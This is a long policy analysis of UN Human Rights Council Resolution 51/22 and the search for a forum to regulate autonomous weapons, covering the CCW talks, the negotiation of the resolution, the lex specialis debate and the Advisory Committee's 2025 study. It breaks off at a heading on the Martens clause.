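# Human Rights Council Resolution 51/22 and the Search for Another Forum on Autonomous Weapons

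## Why campaigners looked beyond the weapons convention

On 7 October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states that promotes human rights, adopted Resolution 51/22, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain*. In it, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, to study the subject, which includes autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention.

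The resolution matters because of where and when the Council adopted it, although it bans nothing and opens no negotiation. States had by then spent eight years discussing autonomous weapons in another Geneva forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Only ten weeks earlier, those talks had ended another session without agreeing on any new rules. The resolution put the subject before a body that can vote and that works with a different branch of law. In 2024, the UN General Assembly cited it alongside the weapons talks in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

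### How the convention works

The CCW dates from 1980 and came into force in 1983. It aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. It is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The main treaty contains only general provisions. UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, notes that every prohibition is in a protocol annexed to the treaty. Protocol IV, for instance, banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they had come into use. A ban on autonomous weapons under the CCW would need a new protocol.

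Adding a protocol to the convention takes several steps. The more than 120 states that are parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. These meetings decide what an expert group may discuss and for how long. Despite its name, the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons is mostly a meeting of diplomats, and any party can attend. It can only make recommendations. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a paper published in December 2021 by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, set out the most likely route to a protocol. The expert group would recommend a negotiating mandate, the review conference would adopt it, and the parties would then negotiate and adopt the text.

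Each of those steps requires consensus, which means that no state formally objects. A single state can therefore block a treaty by objecting at any of the three steps. The rule also covers the expert group's reports, so a state that dislikes a proposal can keep the group from recording in its conclusions that most delegations wanted it.

### The Human Rights Council came first

Autonomous weapons had already reached the UN as a human rights issue. The Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs, independent experts who each report on one problem. In 2010, the rapporteur on extrajudicial executions asked for an expert group on robotic weapons, as his successor, Christof Heyns, noted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Heyns made the weapons the main subject of that report and asked for much more than his predecessor had. *Urgent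 Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) calls Heyns the first UN official to raise the alarm, which is slightly generous given the 2010 request.

Heyns thought it foreseeable that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, and he took seriously the claim that they could save lives, but he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them. He also asked whether it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill. If it is, no level of accuracy makes it right. He recommended that the Council call on all states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring, deploying and using these weapons until they had agreed on an international framework, and that a panel of experts report within a year. He wanted to act quickly because, before a technology exists, people know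 too little about its risks to regulate it well, and afterwards those with a stake in it may prevent regulation altogether.

His report also covered the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, which weapons treaties tend to leave out. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. It lets soldiers kill enemy combatants, even sleeping ones, provided that the soldiers distinguish them from civilians and do not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. International human rights law governs how states treat individuals in peace as well as in war, and outside armed conflict it permits the police to kill only as a last resort, to protect life. Heyns feared that governments would turn autonomous weapons on demonstrators or use them in "wars" against drugs, and he doubted that the machines could meet the stricter human rights standard.

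States debated the report in the Council on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* puts the number of participating states at 24, while Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* lists 20, along with statements for the European Union and the Organization of the Islamic Conference. Both campaign groups report that nobody opposed further discussion and that only the United Kingdom rejected a moratorium. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Brazil and France proposed that the CCW take up the subject, and the European Union, which thought existing humanitarian law sufficient, also asked for a forum that dealt with arms control. Later that year, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014.

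The first change of forum was from the Council to the weapons convention, and Brazil, later a leading advocate of a treaty, was among those who suggested it. In 2022 the Council was partly returning to a subject it had dealt with before, but its topic was wider and its request much milder than Heyns's.

### Eight years of talks

The informal meetings began in May 2014 and continued until December 2016, when the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the expert group. The group first met in 2017. By 2019 it had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. That year, states also widened its mandate to include developing "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a phrase loose enough that some read it as pointing to a treaty and others did not.

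Human rights received less attention once the debate moved to the CCW. Bonnie Docherty writes in Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025) that the convention's parties concentrated on humanitarian law after they took the lead. At least ten states argued in 2021 that human rights law also applied, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, while India and Israel opposed any reference to it. The convention's scope gave the narrower view some support. Article 1, in the 1980 text that RESDAL reproduces, limits the treaty and its protocols to armed conflict, so even a strong protocol would have left police use of autonomous weapons largely unregulated.

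Expectations peaked in 2021. The expert group met for 20 days, more than in any previous year, and the International Committee of the Red Cross came out in favour of binding rules. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Laura Bruun's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes growing support for a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A draft report proposed a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". That language disappeared on the last day, as Stop Killer Robots recounted in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, and the group sent no recommendation on its own future to the Sixth Review Conference.

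That conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, gave the group ten more days of meetings and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, protested in a joint statement that a state should use its veto "responsibly and seldom".

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Human Rights Watch (2021) named Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The Japan Times (2021) put Japan and the United States first, and *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, in Arms Control Today, singled out Russia and the United States. Vincent Boulanin, whose chapter in the next SIPRI yearbook has the same title as Bruun's, attributes much of the failure to Russia, followed by India and Cuba. The lists differ because opposing a treaty is not the same as obstructing a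 text. The United States resisted binding rules but offered a voluntary code of conduct, while Russia objected to nearly everything. Human Rights Watch counts Cuba among the countries calling for new law, yet Boulanin counts it among the opponents of most of the draft.

The campaigners' claim that a majority wanted a treaty holds only if it counts dozens of countries that had endorsed the goal solely through statements by regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Human Rights Watch could name 40 countries that had individually called for new law, and one of them, China, wanted to ban only the use of the weapons.

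By 2022 the positions were on paper. At the chair's invitation states submitted ten written proposals, which Boulanin sorts by their view of existing law:

| Position in 2022 | States behind the proposals |
|---|---|
| New binding rules | Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and others, with a draft protocol; Chile and Mexico; the Non-Aligned Movement |
| Prohibit some systems and regulate others, without insisting on a treaty | China; a European group including France and Germany |
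| Existing law suffices, with voluntary measures to support it | The United States with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom; the United Kingdom alone; Russia |

Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks before the March session. After two days of argument over whether the meeting could go ahead, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, made it informal. In July he tabled a text on possible prohibitions and limits, and most delegations worked on it constructively. Stop Killer Robots describes the last evening in *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*. At 17:15 on Friday the chair returned from private consultations with a draft that no longer contained the sections on prohibitions and regulations. Russia then tried to have civil society groups removed from the room and refused even grammatical changes. Delegations accepted the text at 22:00.

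This account comes from people Russia wanted to eject, but Boulanin's account of the session and the session's official report both agree with it on the main points. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) has four paragraphs of conclusions. One lists the options delegations had discussed, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, without choosing among them. The group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals in the following year.

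During the week, diplomats had argued over whether the CCW was "an" or "the" appropriate forum. Stop Killer Robots now called it a failed forum, and Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, called it the least appropriate forum of all.

The case for patience is that consensus keeps the states that are building these weapons in the talks, and that positions were converging. Boulanin found that even the United States accepted that its proposals and the two-tier approach were not necessarily incompatible. But this convergence made the procedure look worse, because most delegations could agree on the outline of a framework and still could not get it into their own report. The six states that tabled resolution 51/22 that autumn (Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) had all signed a CCW paper that year calling for binding rules.

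### What the Council could offer instead

| | CCW | Human Rights Council |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every state that joins the treaty | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects; others may speak and sponsor texts but not vote |
| Decisions | Consensus | Majority of members present and voting |
| Legal field | Humanitarian law, in armed conflict | Human rights law, in peace and war |
| Treaty-making | Parties can negotiate and adopt binding protocols | Can have a human rights treaty drafted, but the General Assembly normally adopts it |

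If all 47 members of the Human Rights Council vote, 24 can pass a resolution over the objections of any military power, but Council resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states. The Council can commission studies, appoint rapporteurs and agree on political language that diplomats then quote elsewhere. It can also start work on a treaty, as it did in 2014 when it set up a working group on business and human rights, but any resulting treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. The Advisory Committee has even less power, since its experts research and advise when the Council asks them to and cannot adopt resolutions.

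The Council could therefore discuss policing, discrimination and the right to life without Russia's permission, but it had no ready means of producing a weapons ban. In December 2021 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic had recommended negotiating a treaty through an independent process or the General Assembly if the CCW failed, but it had not suggested the Human Rights Council.

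### Three kinds of forum-shifting

Forum-shifting means moving an issue to, or raising it in, another institution whose rules, members or mandate favour a different outcome. The best-known account is by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who called it "regime shifting" in 2004. He studied how developing countries and their allies, unhappy with the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, took the subject to bodies that dealt with biodiversity, public health and human rights. In a 2014 article on "contested multilateralism", Julia Morse and Robert Keohane distinguished moving to an existing institution from creating a new, competing one. Under their definition, a dissatisfied coalition must in both cases use the other institution to challenge the rules or practices of the first.

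States can take the issue of autonomous weapons to another forum in three ways. In *replacement*, they leave the blocked forum and make the law elsewhere. On a *parallel track*, they keep negotiating in the original forum while another handles part of the subject. In *outside norm-building*, they develop language or legal findings elsewhere and use them to press the original forum. A single initiative can begin as one of these and become another.

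Landmines are the classic case of states replacing the CCW with another forum. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Less than six months later Canada invited interested states to Ottawa and announced a separate process. Norway hosted the negotiations in September 1997, and states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty within a year of the launch. By late 2021 it had 164 parties. The CCW protocol stayed in force for states that would not accept a ban.

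Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. After the CCW again failed to act, Norway and six other states led a process to ban them, and 107 countries adopted the ban in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months after the process began. Both negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but neither held a vote. The clinic argues that the possibility of a vote was enough to let states seek an ambitious treaty without fearing a veto.

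The precedents are an imperfect fit for autonomous weapons. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, and survivors of the weapons lobbied the negotiators. In 2022 most of the leading investors in military autonomy opposed a treaty, and there was no comparable group of survivors. The clinic replies that a treaty can influence states that never join, noting that by its count the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since the 2008 ban.

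Resolution 51/22 requested a study, which could not replace a treaty negotiation but could run parallel to one or help build norms outside it. Morse and Keohane define the use of a second venue as a challenge only if its users intend it as one, and the resolution's sponsors presented the Council's work as a complement to the weapons talks.

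## How resolution 51/22 was negotiated and adopted

Austria and Panama led the work on the resolution. Costa Rica, Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay joined them in tabling a draft on 30 September 2022, a week before the Council adopted it. None of the six was a Council member that year, so none could vote on the resolution.

The sponsors sought consensus on the resolution, although a majority would have been enough to adopt it. Panama's delegate explained in the debate of 7 October that they had held four rounds of informal consultations and a number of bilateral meetings to that end (UN Human Rights Council, *Summary record of the 42nd meeting*, 2022). This was an odd way to use a forum whose main attraction was that it could vote, and the sponsors gave up some of their wording in the process.

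### The text

The Council had taken up new technologies before, but ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation that took part in the negotiations, observed in *UN* (2022), its review of the session, that those earlier initiatives contained little about military uses. Resolution 51/22 addressed those uses in a page and a half. The final version, in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2022), has twelve preambular paragraphs, which give the Council's reasons, and three operative paragraphs, which contain its decisions. None of them contains the phrase "autonomous weapons" or the name of the CCW.

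The Council stated that human rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person, and that it is therefore imperative for a human to remain "central in the use of force". It did not define "central" or specify whether the human has to approve each attack or only set the conditions for it.

The Council recognised that the use of new military technologies may "in certain circumstances" cause or facilitate violations of human rights law and humanitarian law. Some of these technologies may rely on data that do not represent the people they affect. For example, a recognition system trained mostly on images of one population may misjudge members of another. The Council noted that such systems can reproduce existing discrimination and behave unpredictably, and it wanted states to respect human rights law from the conception and design of data-driven technologies onwards.

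The Council recalled the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which it had endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights wherever it operates. The Council only encouraged states and companies to implement the principles, which are not a treaty.

In the resolution's short operative part, the Council asked the Advisory Committee to study the human rights implications of these technologies in time for its sixtieth session in September 2025. It told the Committee to seek the views of states, UN bodies, civil society, companies and academics, among others. This requirement mattered to campaigners because Russia had tried ten weeks earlier to have civil society groups removed from the weapons talks. The Council also decided to "remain seized of the matter", a UN formula that keeps a subject open without fixing a date or a next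 step.

### A week of redrafting

The sponsors read out their last changes on the day of adoption. GCHRAGD's *Action on Draft Resolutions* (2022), a Geneva human rights centre's table of the session's decisions, lists five revised paragraphs. Comparing the UN Human Rights Council's tabled draft with the final text shows how each one changed.

| Paragraph | Tabled draft, 30 September | Adopted text, 7 October |
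|---|---|---|
| Preamble 6, business | Singled out companies that design, make, buy, sell or transfer military technologies | Refers only to business enterprises in general |
| Preamble 7, dignity | "human decision-making over the use of force", and a central "human element" | "a human remaining central in the use of force" |
| Preamble 8, violations | "especially certain forms of automated decision-making"; non-state actors might acquire and misuse the technologies | Technologies that rely on data sets, algorithms and machine learning, among other things; non-state actors might acquire them |
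| Preamble 11, need for a study | Takes account of discussions "in the field of international humanitarian law" | Takes account of discussions "within the United Nations system" |
| Operative 1, the request | Takes account of discussions "about the applicable legal framework" | Takes account of discussions "within the United Nations system" |

Russia probably influenced the first three changes. It had submitted three amendments, and its delegate told the Council that it had withdrawn them because the sponsors had agreed to take account of its concerns about the paragraphs affected. Other delegations may have wanted the same deletions. The United States, for example, did not want automated decision-making treated as a hazard. Its delegate said that American forces had used forms of it to apply humanitarian law better, and gave precision-guided weapons as an example of technology that reduces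 the risk to civilians.

Some changes mattered more than others. Arms companies are still business enterprises, so the Guiding Principles apply to them whether or not the Council names them. The new wording on algorithms is less focused than the old but covers at least as much, because it includes both software that advises a commander and software that acts alone. The loss of "human decision-making" was more serious, because an officer who launches a weapon or an official who approves its purchase can be central to the use of force without deciding whom the weapon attacks. The phrase "a human" partly makes up for this loss, since it is harder to explain away than "the human element", which a state could claim to find in the programming.

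The two changes to the references to other talks affected the resolution's meaning. The phrase "discussions about the applicable legal framework" had implied that states still disagreed about which law applied. The final text removes that implication and refers instead to the institutions where the discussions were taking place.

The sponsors had made a bigger concession earlier. Mexico said it would have preferred to "retain" a reference to meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. The draft of 30 September does not contain this reference, so the sponsors must have dropped it during the informal consultations. Reaching Critical Will's *October 2022 E-News* (2022) reports that some states opposed the phrase and others defended it, but does not name the opponents.

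Pakistan "deeply regretted" the opposition. Its delegate also stated for the record that nothing in the resolution could be read as legitimising weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The United Kingdom spoke instead of "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The United States agreed that the human element was central but denied that it was a legal requirement. Nobody in the debate defended removing people altogether. States disagreed about whether to endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" in a consensus text, which its supporters could then have quoted in the weapons talks.

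Some early accounts of the resolution make it look stronger than it is. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *UN HRC 51* (2022), published six days after the resolution was adopted without a vote, quotes the words on automated decision-making as though they were still in the text. UN Geneva's press summary, *Human Rights Council Adopts Six Resolutions* (2022), gives a version of the request for a study that had been replaced.

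### The dispute over the forum

Twelve delegations spoke on the draft, and most of them addressed whether the Council should be discussing it. Speakers repeatedly objected that the Council had no authority over the subject and that its involvement would duplicate or damage work under way elsewhere, often raising both objections in the same speech.

Russia challenged the Council's authority most broadly. It spoke as an observer because the General Assembly had suspended it from the Council in April over the invasion of Ukraine. Its delegate argued that the Council's remit covered neither the topic nor any issue in the draft, and that each UN body had been set up for a specific purpose with suitable experts. The delegate said military technology belonged "first and foremost" to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva, and that such issues should also stay within the CCW. Both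 work by consensus, and the Conference has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Russia added that "new and emerging technologies" and "the military domain" had no agreed definitions, and that the resolution could create artificial barriers to military cooperation.

In *General Comments by India on Consideration of the Resolution* (2022), the Permanent Mission of India called the subject "extraneous to the mandate" of the Council. India considered the scope too broad. The United Kingdom also thought the draft went outside the mandate.

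The sponsors replied that the Council was responsible for all human rights, including those that weapons threaten. Panama called the Council the "ideal forum" for examining the effect on life, security and dignity. Paraguay pointed out that UN human rights bodies had been dealing with such weapons for years, and cited the special rapporteur on executions, the Secretary-General and a former High Commissioner for Human Rights. Mexico argued that human rights law and humanitarian law reinforce each other, so the Council had to consider the subject urgently.

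The sponsors had the better argument on the Council's authority. The Council was not proposing to write rules for weapons, and its general mandate contains no exception for military matters. It had also debated Heyns's report on autonomous weapons in 2013, when no state opposed further discussion. States do not apply the objection very consistently. Reaching Critical Will reports that, at the session where the Council adopted resolution 51/22, four nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan) argued that the Council was the wrong place to discuss the legacy of American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. Yet Pakistan, which has long wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, considered the Council a suitable place to discuss those weapons.

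India, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had a more practical worry, that the Council might repeat or intrude on the expert group's work. Austria answered that the other forums "had a different focus". Human Rights Watch (2025) later made the same point about the CCW. It wants a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but the record of the weapons talks supports its point, and India itself had helped to keep human rights law out of those talks. If states had followed India's advice in both places, they would not have discussed the human rights side of these weapons in either. India could defend that result only by arguing that human rights law has little to add in war, which is a claim about the law, not about the choice of forum.

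Poland's delegate warned that the resolution might undermine the legitimacy of the expert group. The delegate argued that Russia's aggression against Ukraine made the group even more important, because it balanced military necessity against humanitarian requirements. Poland thus reached much the same conclusion about the forum as Russia.

This worry deserves more weight than the complaint about mandates. Consensus talks depend on states believing that they have to bargain there. If a coalition can get useful language from a body that votes, it may have less reason to compromise in consensus talks. The United States seems to have anticipated this. Its delegate said that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the resolution's language in other forums. Washington attaches caveats to many UN texts, but this one would have been unnecessary if nobody were likely to reuse the language elsewhere.

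Two states took positions in between. Pakistan proposed that consensus forums handle the security side of lethal autonomous weapons and that the Council address their effect on human rights. It hoped the study would clarify meaningful human control from a human rights perspective. South Korea agreed that a study was needed, and asked the Advisory Committee to take account of the expert group's discussions and build on its own earlier report on digital technologies. China, a member of the Council, did not speak on the draft.

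Russia has not softened since. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the Russian Federation called transferring the issue to any other platform "counterproductive".

### Humanitarian law as *lex specialis*

The United States made the strongest legal objection. Its delegate said that the Advisory Committee should work from the principle that humanitarian law is a *lex specialis* governing armed conflict, including the military's use of new technologies. A *lex specialis* is a more specific body of law that takes priority over a more general one or guides how lawyers read it. The British delegate similarly said that humanitarian law is the proper law for regulating the conduct of hostilities, and that the draft blurred the line between war and peace.

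How much a human rights body can say about battlefield weapons depends on which version of the principle one accepts. If humanitarian law *displaces* human rights law in war, the body can say almost nothing. If humanitarian law only *guides the interpretation* of human rights law, both apply and the body can still address these weapons, although it must often look to humanitarian law for the answer.

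In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the right to life, continues to apply in war. It rejected some states' argument that the Covenant protected people only in peacetime and that the law of armed conflict alone dealt with unlawful killing in war. The Covenant allows states to suspend particular rights in an emergency, but not the right to life. However, it prohibits only *arbitrary* killing, and the Court held that in hostilities the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law (*lex specialis*), determines what is arbitrary.

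The opinion therefore partly supports each side. The United States is right that humanitarian law supplies the test for a killing in battle, but that does not exclude human rights law, or the Human Rights Council, from the discussion. The Court added in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory that some matters fall under humanitarian law alone, some under human rights law alone and some under both.

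General comment 36, which Paraguay cited in the debate, goes further. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant and is separate from the Council, issued it in 2018 to explain the right to life. The Committee described human rights law and humanitarian law as complementary. It accepted that lethal force which complies with humanitarian law is in general not arbitrary, but added that breaches of humanitarian law that endanger civilians also violate the right to life. It also said that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant law. This places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, much as Heyns had done.

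General comments carry weight with courts and lawyers, but they do not bind states. The United States has another argument, which it did not use that morning. It has long maintained that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. The Committee rejects this view, but if it were correct, most American military operations would fall outside the Covenant regardless of *lex specialis*.

Even on the Committee's reading, human rights law adds little to the rules on whom soldiers may attack. If an autonomous weapon strikes a lawful target in battle and its users have taken the required precautions, human rights law and the law of armed conflict will usually lead to the same result. Human rights law adds more before and after the attack, for instance on discrimination in the data or the duty to investigate deaths and give families a remedy.

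The objection fails for police use, where no special law takes priority and the stricter human rights standard applies alone. A machine that attacks whoever matches a profile cannot easily determine whether killing is necessary in a particular case. The CCW does not cover such uses, so the peacetime scope that troubled the United Kingdom was also the best reason to involve the Council.

The resolution deals with technology "in the military domain" and does not mention the police, so the sponsors' best legal argument was only marginally within its scope. However, armies do carry out policing, and equipment moves between armies and police forces. ARTICLE 19 was already worried about military technologies spreading into law enforcement. Privacy International's *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*, written for the Advisory Committee's study, described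 an increasingly blurred line between military and civilian technology, with examples from the group's work on facial recognition.

*Lex specialis* therefore gave the Advisory Committee good reason to be careful about battlefield killing, but it was a poor reason for the Council to avoid the subject. The Council kept a preambular paragraph calling the two bodies of law "complementary and mutually reinforcing", and the United States complained that the text did not adequately reflect the primacy of humanitarian law. The UK still held its view in 2024, when it described humanitarian law and the existing rules on weapons in its own submission as the suitable framework for new military capabilities.

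### Why the objectors let it pass

Any member of the Council could have asked for a vote, and members did so several times that day. The Council voted 29 to 3, with 15 abstentions, on Afghanistan, and 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, on appointing a special rapporteur on Russia. It also rejected two Russian amendments to a resolution on transitional justice, by 22 to 11 and 24 to 2. By accommodating Russia, the sponsors avoided a vote on its amendments on military technology. The Council might well have rejected those too, but this was less certain because several of Russia's usual opponents shared its doubts about the forum on this subject.

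A vote would have achieved little for the objectors. The resolution asked only for a study, which was three years away. It also required no addition to the UN budget, whereas the resolutions on Afghanistan and transitional justice each needed about $1.5 million. A state that forced a vote would have had to explain why it opposed even studying the human rights effects of these technologies, and might have lost anyway.

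States could also record their objections without voting. The United Kingdom, Poland and the United States criticised the text but joined the consensus. Before joining, the United Kingdom and the United States also said how the Advisory Committee should approach its work. India repeated that the Council was the wrong forum but did not ask for a vote. Russia distanced itself from the consensus, which was the most it could do as an observer.

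France's delegate acknowledged that a discussion in the Council would be useful, insisted that it must not prejudice the work of other forums, and announced that France would abstain. Because the resolution was adopted without a vote, France could not abstain, and its reservation appears only in the record of the debate. ECNL called the adoption "unanimous", which overstates the support, since one state had disowned the decision and France had intended to abstain.

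By the time of the decision, Armenia, Greece, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Paraguay, South Africa and Switzerland had joined the sponsors, along with the State of Palestine, according to a list Reaching Critical Will gave soon afterwards. The sponsors had dropped the phrase "meaningful human control" to get the resolution to a decision. The mandate still allowed the Advisory Committee to use the phrase in its study, and Pakistan had already asked it to.

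## What the 2025 study says and how states received it

The Advisory Committee spent more than two years on the study. It set up a drafting group early in 2023, and by February 2025 the group included 14 of the committee's 18 members, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025). Buhm-Suk Baek of South Korea chaired the group, and Javier Palummo of Uruguay, its rapporteur, presented the draft. Uruguay was one of the six countries that had tabled the resolution, though committee members do not represent their governments.

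In August 2023 the Committee heard from Erica Harper of the Geneva Academy, a research institute for humanitarian law and human rights. She spoke about the risks that arise when military technologies are put to other uses (Geneva Academy, *Our Expert Inputs UN Discussion on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies*, 2023). The Committee also sent out a questionnaire and received 22 replies, a small number given how widely the Council had told it to consult.

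Delegations commented on the work during 2024 and discussed a full draft on 18 February 2025. Three days later, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee decided without a vote to finalise the text and send it to the Council. The final version, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2025), is dated 14 July.

The conclusions changed little between February and July, but the Committee revised some of the legal wording. Kanaga Raja (2025), reporting on the draft for Third World Network, quoted a sentence that called compliance with both human rights law and humanitarian law essential. In the final version, the Committee replaced both terms with "international law", and it did the same in at least one other passage. The change may only have been meant to save words, but the shorter phrase is also easier to accept for a government that thinks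 only one of the two bodies of law applies.

### A subject wider than weapons

The Advisory Committee defined the military domain as the operating environment of armed forces and activities related to defence, and it included security forces. Resolution 51/22 does not mention the police, so this definition settled a question the sponsors had left open. It allowed the Committee to discuss border surveillance and law enforcement, where human rights law can add the most.

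The study defined new and emerging technologies as those still in development or recently brought into service. Such technologies are not always weapons, and nearly all are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The same face-recognition software can check a traveller's passport or help a soldier pick out a target. Rules that apply only to weapons can therefore fail to cover software that armies use to choose targets.

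The Committee therefore followed the technologies through their life cycle, from design and training to deployment, use and disposal. This suits human rights law because many problems begin long before anyone fires a weapon, such as when developers choose unrepresentative data. Others can arise at disposal, if an army sells surplus equipment without erasing the personal information on it.

Because the study covers so many subjects, it treats autonomous weapons in little depth. Its section on them runs to nine of the study's 93 paragraphs, fewer than half as many as the Committee gave to human enhancement, policing, psychological operations, biotechnology, nuclear command and directed-energy weapons combined.

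### Which law applies, and who checks the weapons

The Committee started from the premise that human rights law, including the right to life, applies in war alongside humanitarian law. The United States had asked it in 2022 to treat humanitarian law as a *lex specialis*, but the Committee's legal section did not take up that argument. It came closest to doing so in the passage on policing, where it accepted that humanitarian law mainly governs force in armed conflict and that the police must meet a stricter standard. This position is sensible, but the Committee would have been harder to dismiss if it had also explained which battlefield questions human rights law can settle by itself.

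Its most practical legal advice concerned weapon reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the Protocol or any other international law binding on that party would prohibit its use. Military lawyers typically study the design and test results, and may reject the weapon or attach conditions to its use. The Committee noted that some states outside the Protocol also carry out reviews.

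Autonomy makes these reviews harder because an autonomous weapon, unlike a rifle, changes what it does in response to its surroundings. Reviewers have to test it in many scenarios and examine the data behind its algorithms. The Advisory Committee wanted lawyers to take part from the design stage, while engineers can still change the system. It also wanted them to consider the right to life, discrimination, privacy and unintended consequences. Article 36 already covers "any other rule" of applicable law, so the Committee was asking states to apply an existing duty more fully.

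Article 36 has two weaknesses that better testing would not fix. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. National human rights institutions complained in a submission on the Asia Pacific Forum's website that the article "contains no mechanism to ensure accountability of reviews". They proposed a new special rapporteur on military technologies, independent of states. The Committee instead recommended that states prioritize sharing their reviews, but sharing would be voluntary and governments usually keep reviews secret. The article also applies only to warfare, so it would not require a police force to review a drone it bought for crowd control.

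The Committee described "due diligence" in more general terms, as a state's duty to make a proper effort to prevent violations, including those by private actors, but not to guarantee success. The duty arises, it said, when the state knows of the risk and has the means to prevent the violation. A government that licenses the sale of targeting software to an army it knows is attacking civilians would meet both conditions. The Committee conceded that the related duty under humanitarian law, to "ensure respect" for the rules, still lacks a precise definition.

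Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies of any size should look for possible harm to human rights, prevent or reduce it, and account for what they did. The Committee repeated a UN working group's finding that arms companies often fail to do this adequately, especially when their products are used in conflicts. It called on states to turn the principles into obligations for domestic firms.

### AI, decision support and autonomy

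The Advisory Committee described AI as an "enabling" technology because armies build it into many other systems. It distinguished decision-support tools, which help a person choose, from autonomous systems, which can act with little or no human intervention. A program that ranks suspected command posts for an officer to approve is decision support, while a drone that picks a target and attacks it is autonomous. A system can also be autonomous without AI, as when a simple sensor triggers a weapon.

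This distinction matters in law, but it can become unclear in practice. People tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, particularly under pressure, so an officer with ten seconds to approve a target may have only nominal control. The Committee explained this tendency, known as automation bias, in its discussion of nuclear weapons, but it applies at least as much to ordinary targeting, where commanders approve far more strikes.

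States still have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the Committee did not propose one. Its working description, systems that act with limited or no human intervention, is broader than many states would accept. It could include a weapon that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can call off the attack.

The Committee raised four human rights problems:

- **Dignity:** software that sorts and targets people treats them as data and leaves no room for moral judgement. The Committee drew this objection from Heyns but did not consider the usual reply, that an artillery shell shows its victims no more respect.
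- **Bias:** a system may mistake a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. This is one of the few examples in the study that show exactly how a flaw in software could get someone killed.
- **Opacity:** many AI systems are "black boxes" whose reasoning even their developers cannot fully explain. A victim's family may then be unable to prove what went wrong. The Committee welcomed research on explainable AI but warned that greater openness can expose private data and security weaknesses.
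- **Accountability:** a prosecutor may struggle to show that any individual is criminally responsible for what a machine did, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

The Committee probably overstated the difficulty of holding states, as opposed to individuals, responsible. It asked whether the existing rules, which assume human agents, are enough to attribute a highly autonomous weapon's conduct to a state. But armed forces are organs of the state, and their decision to launch a weapon is the state's own act, whatever the weapon does next. A 2022 draft by the chair of the expert group, which the Committee cited, took this view. It is harder to determine whether a state breaks any rule when its weapon malfunctions in an unforeseeable way. If the state tested the weapon properly and took every feasible precaution, attributing the strike to it does not establish that it acted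 unlawfully.

### The dispute over the Martens clause

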